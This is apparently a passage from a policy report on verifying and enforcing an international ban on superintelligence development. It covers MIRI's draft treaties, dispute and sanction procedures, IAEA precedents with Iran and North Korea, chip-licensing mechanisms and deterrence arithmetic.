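MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If one project controlled just 10,000 of them, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days and one of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. The project would also be at the edge of what satellites can reliably detect. MIRI thinks the number of missing chips will probably be low enough not to be a major concern, but says this is hard to predict. These figures support that view only if the chips are scattered among owners who don't cooperate, or if the hidden project needs far more than 10^26 FLOP.

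Control over chips would do less to stop secret research. MIRI cites an early study in which about two thirds of the recent AI innovations examined had needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. It hopes that a list of approved methods would stop a secret project from testing new ideas on monitored chips, though the project could still use its own chips. MIRI also accepts that verification would be harder once AI systems can do much of the research, because watching a short list of people would then be less useful.

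A reader of MIRI's reply raised the possibility of drug cartels, which have money, experience with unusual technology and a record of surviving attempts to destroy them. The reader expected that under a ban many idle chips would be available and some researchers would be willing to defect. MIRI answered that most chips would stay in legal use running existing models and that few people know how to build frontier AI, but it still called the problem non-trivial.

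A state has advantages that a cartel lacks, including loyal institutions, secure sites and control over its own police. But it has to keep construction workers, engineers and suppliers quiet for years while foreign agencies look for them. One forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in a hidden building seems feasible for a determined great power. A secret programme that keeps up with the frontier for a decade seems much less feasible, because it would need a steady supply of new chips and people, and every addition is another chance of discovery.

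Nobody outside a secret AI programme would know how far it had got. One suggestion is that the international authorities run a closely supervised project of their own, using only as many chips as they think a cheater could have, to see what is possible with that many. MIRI is undecided about this idea. The project would reduce uncertainty about secret rivals, but only by developing the technology that the agreement exists to prevent.

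## Escalation when a state does not comply

If enhanced scrutiny doesn't resolve a case, the agreement's governing council has to decide what the state did and how other members should respond. A faulty clock and a forbidden training run can both make a site's log wrong, so the council has to tell such cases apart before it punishes anyone, and it may have only weeks to do so.

### Faults, breaches and violations

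The table shows one illustrative way to divide the cases and the burden of proof.

| Class | Example | What the Verifier must prove | What the state must prove | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | A meter fails for two days | Evidence is missing or inconsistent | The cause, if possible with someone else's records | Repair and temporary extra checks |
| Procedural breach | Logs arrive a week late, or guards turn inspectors away | The state had a duty and didn't meet it | Any excuse, such as a fire | Warning, more monitoring, limits on the site |
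| Substantive violation | A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP without approval | The run took place, shown by at least two independent kinds of evidence | Nothing until the Verifier has presented that evidence | Halt, surrender of chips, sanctions |

The state knows far more about its own data centres than the Verifier does, so the Verifier can reasonably require it to explain a gap in its records. Treating a poor explanation as proof of a forbidden run is less reasonable, because honest companies lose records too. A missing transcript could count as a procedural breach on its own, but as evidence of a violation only when combined with other evidence, such as power readings that fit a large training run.

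The Verifier shouldn't have to prove a motive, because doing so is almost impossible. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It counts any unauthorised AI development above the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This rule is harsh on a company that exceeds the limit through a programming mistake. The draft requires a state that discovers such a run to report and halt it, and the run may resume only with approval. A sensible agreement would also promise milder treatment to states that report themselves.

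Neither of MIRI's drafts links the response to the seriousness of the breach. Once the council finds a violation, it has the same list of measures to choose from, whether the state filed its register late or trained a forbidden model. The drafts also set no standard of proof for the finding. A maximum response for each class of breach would make it harder for a rival to justify sanctions over a late log.

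### Refusal as evidence

A refusal to admit inspectors can be a breach in itself, but it may not show that the state is hiding a forbidden run. The building might contain codebreaking equipment or weapons research that the agreement doesn't cover.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation if innocent states would rarely refuse. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a site hides a forbidden run, and that a guilty state would refuse entry 90 percent of the time.

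| Innocent states that would refuse | Chance of guilt after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 45% | 18% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |

The Verifier can make a refusal more informative by first offering managed access. Many innocent states would refuse to let foreigners walk freely through a military computing centre, but far fewer would refuse a visit limited to checking serial numbers and cables.

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how hard it can be to interpret a refusal. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of those sites since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason prevented access.

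Iran blames the attacks for its reduced cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation under a law that cited safety concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the bombing. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect.

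That is a plausible reason to keep people away from damaged buildings. But Iran has also failed to provide updated reports on its nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and a report doesn't require anyone to enter a bombed site. The day before the bombing began, the IAEA's board had also found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites.

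The IAEA says it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, but it avoids calling Iran's refusal of inspections proof of guilt. An AI agreement could use a similar verdict of "unable to verify". The chips in question would then stay off until inspectors had checked them, even if no one had found that the state had trained a forbidden model.

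### MIRI's dispute procedure

MIRI's two drafts set out almost the same procedure:

1. A state that suspects another notifies it, the council and the director-general. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
2. If this doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the council for help or request a challenge inspection. The council can have its technical staff collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
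3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities or make it surrender hardware. It can also call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, the council can recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shortens this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, but acknowledges that even this may be too long.

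The council has no deadline for its own finding on compliance, which could cause a much longer delay. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the council 24 hours to seek consensus on technical changes before it votes. The same limit could apply to compliance decisions once the evidence is complete.

Surrendering hardware would do little to prevent a run unless the state gave up nearly all of it. If the council took 20,000 H100s, worth about $600 million, from the hypothetical state's 100,000, the rest could complete a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days instead of 29. To stretch the run to a year, the council would have to take about 92,000.

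The two drafts differ most in who can block a finding. Each council votes on findings by the same rule it uses for challenge inspections. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a majority is enough and no member has a veto. The later draft requires "unanimous consensus", in the words of MIRI's *Summary*, so its council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. MIRI gives them this power on the grounds that no agreement would work without both, but it leaves the procedure weakest against the two states with the most advanced AI.

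### Sabotage and force

Under both drafts, a member may take Protective Actions without waiting for the council's recommendation if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to. The target may be outside the agreement. Permitted measures include cyberattacks on AI development, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

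Under the drafts, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come before an attack, except in emergencies. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to annex territory or change a government. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

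MIRI's case for threatening force rests on its belief that superintelligence could kill everyone, which would make any later penalty worthless. Some leaders might also expect superintelligence to benefit them and pursue it despite sanctions. The threat is meant to deter these leaders, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that stating it openly makes it more effective. States have used force against weapons programmes without a treaty clause threatening it, and the draft cites the US bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the strikes of June 2025. Written limits on force might restrain states that would otherwise attack on their own terms.

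One objection is that the evidence may be wrong. In the earlier illustration of false alarms, only 38 percent of alarms were true even when two independent tests agreed. The drafts don't define "credible evidence", and intelligence agencies can be confident but mistaken. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that searchers never found.

A state could also use the clause as a pretext to destroy a competitor's data centres. It would judge the evidence and choose the targets itself, and review would come only after the damage. Under the later draft's consensus rule, the United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The requirement to try sanctions first offers little protection, because the attacking state can always present a 29-day run as an emergency.

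The greatest danger is war. A nuclear-armed state that knew it was innocent would find it hardest to keep the promise not to retaliate, and a state outside the agreement would never have made that promise. The drafts invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack.

Iran's case also casts doubt on how much force achieves. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody outside Iran can account for its enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. A new war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. An attack on a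 data centre could similarly destroy the chips while the state expels the inspectors and keeps a copy of the model elsewhere.

An agreement could reduce some of these risks by requiring a state to offer the target an immediate inspection before attacking. An innocent state could then avoid the attack by accepting, though a guilty one could use the time to move the model.

### North Korea, Iran and the Security Council

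At the IAEA, a case of non-compliance goes from the inspectors to the 35-nation board, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose binding measures only with nine votes in favour and no veto by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The table compares three cases.

| Case | Board finds non-compliance | Board reports to the Council | What followed there |
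|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | Same decision | A resolution without sanctions on 11 May 1993 |
| Iran, first referral | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006, after 133 days | Demands in July 2006, sanctions in December |
| Iran, second referral | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026, after 454 days | New sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them |

The North Korean case moved fastest. The IAEA requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. Its board backed the request on 25 February, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March. The case reached the Security Council 51 days after the inspection request, and 40 days later the Council passed a resolution urging North Korea to reconsider.

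North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994 but later collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The quick referral to the UN Security Council had helped start negotiations, but it didn't keep North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

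Iran's first referral led to several rounds of sanctions, which the Council suspended under a nuclear deal in 2015. The second was much slower. The IAEA had been investigating the uranium traces since 2018, and after its finding in June 2025 the board put off the report to the Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). (Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, but the board's resolution that month was a later one, which told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium.)

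The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that IAEA chief Rafael Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October. In November, he told the board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

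These delays would be far more damaging under an AI agreement. The invented state's chips could complete three forbidden runs in the 91 days between the IAEA's request to North Korea and the Council's resolution, and 15 in the 454 days between the finding against Iran and the referral. The delays would matter less if the state used only one of its 20 sites, because a single run would then take about 19 months.

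A temporary order that needs no vote could help. MIRI's drafts already let the director-general change training limits for 30 days in urgent cases, and a similar power could cover a freeze on suspicious chips.

A second option is to reverse the effect of a veto. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a participant's complaint would restore the old sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. A similar rule in an AI agreement would prevent a veto from blocking sanctions, but it couldn't force powerful states to apply them.

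### Cutting off or slowing the chips

Technical measures could act faster than diplomats. The ratings in this table come mostly from Ansari.

| Response | Status in 2026 | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended chip supply | In use through export controls | Governments of supplier countries |
| Suspended cloud accounts | In use | Cloud providers and their governments |
| Expiring chip licences | Needs research and development | Whoever signs the licences |
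| Reduced performance | Proposed for AI chips, though Intel has sold a similar way to unlock features | Whoever signs the licences |
| Remote disablement | Needs research and development, and politically speculative | Whoever can withhold a licence or send the stop signal |

Suspending the chip supply is the most practical measure, but it doesn't affect chips the state already has. The invented state could lose every future delivery and still finish a run in 29 days. The threat of suspension matters more to a state that wants to keep up with the frontier for years. Suspending cloud accounts takes effect immediately, but a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a state that owns its chips doesn't need an account.

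An expiring licence would disable a non-compliant state's chips unless it was renewed. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential circuitry. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables its part of the circuitry, and the chip stops working until the owner gets a newly signed licence. This happens without a stop signal, so the owner can't prevent it by disconnecting the chip from the network. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area.

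A gentler design from RAND would cut a chip's performance to 1 percent of normal when its licence expires. At that speed, the hypothetical state's chips would take about eight years to complete a forbidden run.

If licences lasted 30 days, the state could renew them for all its chips and finish a run before any expired. Weekly or daily licences would stop the run much earlier, but they would leave less time to fix a fault in the licensing system before lawful work stopped.

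If the system wrongly stopped each of the 20 sites for one day in every thousand, the state would have about seven shutdowns a year, each costing $240,000 in computing time at $2 per chip-hour. The state could tolerate that. A cyberattack that blocked renewals everywhere would be far worse, because it could stop hospitals and emergency services in many countries at once.

Licences could expire on different days to give engineers time to respond. The agreement could also exempt a small number of chips for essential services. If the invented state had 2,000 exempt chips, a forbidden run on them would take about four years.

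Control of the licences is the harder political problem, because few states would let a rival decide whether their data centres run. The joint approval described earlier for firmware could help, but its effect depends on whether the parties must approve renewals or shutdowns. If every party must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing, whereas a shutdown that needs unanimous agreement can be blocked by an ally of the accused state. A majority rule prevents a single party from doing either.

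Remote enforcement through hardware would not affect hidden chips that lack the mechanism. Ansari cites a description of it as "highly speculative" and "unproven". An agreement that started soon would have to rely on export controls, cloud providers and people who physically switch off the chips.

### When cheating pays

A simple inequality connects detection with punishment. Cheating pays if

G > p × L

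Here G is the gain from cheating, p is the probability of detection and L is the loss from the penalty. But detection doesn't guarantee punishment, since a veto may block it. If q is the probability that other states punish a violation they have detected, the condition becomes

G > p × q × L

In this made-up example, the forbidden model is worth $10 billion to the state.

| p | q | L | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
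|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | $20 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
| 90% | 100% | $20 billion | $18 billion | No |
| 90% | 20% | $20 billion | $3.6 billion | Yes |
| 90% | 20% | $60 billion | $10.8 billion | No |

In the second row of the table, better sensors deter a state from cheating, but in the third row cheating becomes worthwhile again because a veto is likely. Money spent on detection could therefore be wasted if nobody expects a response to cheating.

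The inequality assumes that the state keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. If they always caught it early enough to stop the run, the average gain in the first row would fall to $7 billion, only slightly more than the expected penalty. Early detection therefore deters cheating even when the penalty stays the same.

Larger penalties also cost honest states more. If an honest state has a 1 percent chance each year of being punished over a false finding, a $20 billion penalty costs it an average of $200 million a year, and a $60 billion penalty costs it $600 million. Some states might therefore prefer not to join.

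Real leaders don't know these numbers and may not calculate this way. A government that expects AI to decide a war might consider the gain almost unlimited, especially if it thinks its rival is cheating. A leader who shares MIRI's fear of extinction would see no gain and wouldn't need to be threatened. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so a very large penalty may be less believable than a moderate one.

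### Appeal and the return to routine checks

Neither draft lets the accused state appeal to a separate body. A state can complain to the council about misuse of Protective Actions, but the council may have recommended those actions. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a conference of all members considers compliance matters that the council reports, but it only has to meet once a year. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice.

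An AI agreement could let a state appeal to a standing panel of judges and engineers who had no part in the original decision. The panel might have, say, ten days to review the evidence. Temporary limits on the chips would stay in force during the review, because otherwise a guilty state could appeal just to finish its training run. Irreversible measures would have to wait for the panel's ruling, so inspectors would seal surrendered chips instead of destroying them.

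If the finding turns out to be wrong, the Verifier should publish the correction as widely as it published the accusation and lift the restrictions immediately. It can't erase the original entry from a hash-linked log, but it can add a signed correction. It should also pay for the damage. A wrongful 30-day shutdown of one of the invented state's sites would cost about $7.2 million in computing time, which an international fund could cover.

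A state that has broken the rules has little reason to cooperate unless doing so can end the measures against it. MIRI's drafts specify when Protective Actions end, for example when the agreement's authorities certify that the forbidden activity has stopped. They don't specify when extra monitoring or sanctions end, or whether the state gets its chips back. When the council imposes each measure, it could set a condition for ending it. For example, it could return the chips once inspectors have accounted for every chip in the Register, and end the extra monitoring after six months without another breach.

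The IAEA has made a similar proposal to Iran, with "incremental steps" that would lead back to normal inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran says it will accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. That leaves inspectors with little to offer by themselves, since they can't lift sanctions or promise that nobody will bomb the sites again.

Even full cooperation might not fill a long gap in the record, since inspectors can't remeasure past computation as they can uranium. If the hypothetical state kept them out for a year and a half, its chips would have had time for 18 forbidden runs. The Verifier could interview staff and ask for transcripts, but the other members might have to accept the state's return without ever knowing what it had trained.
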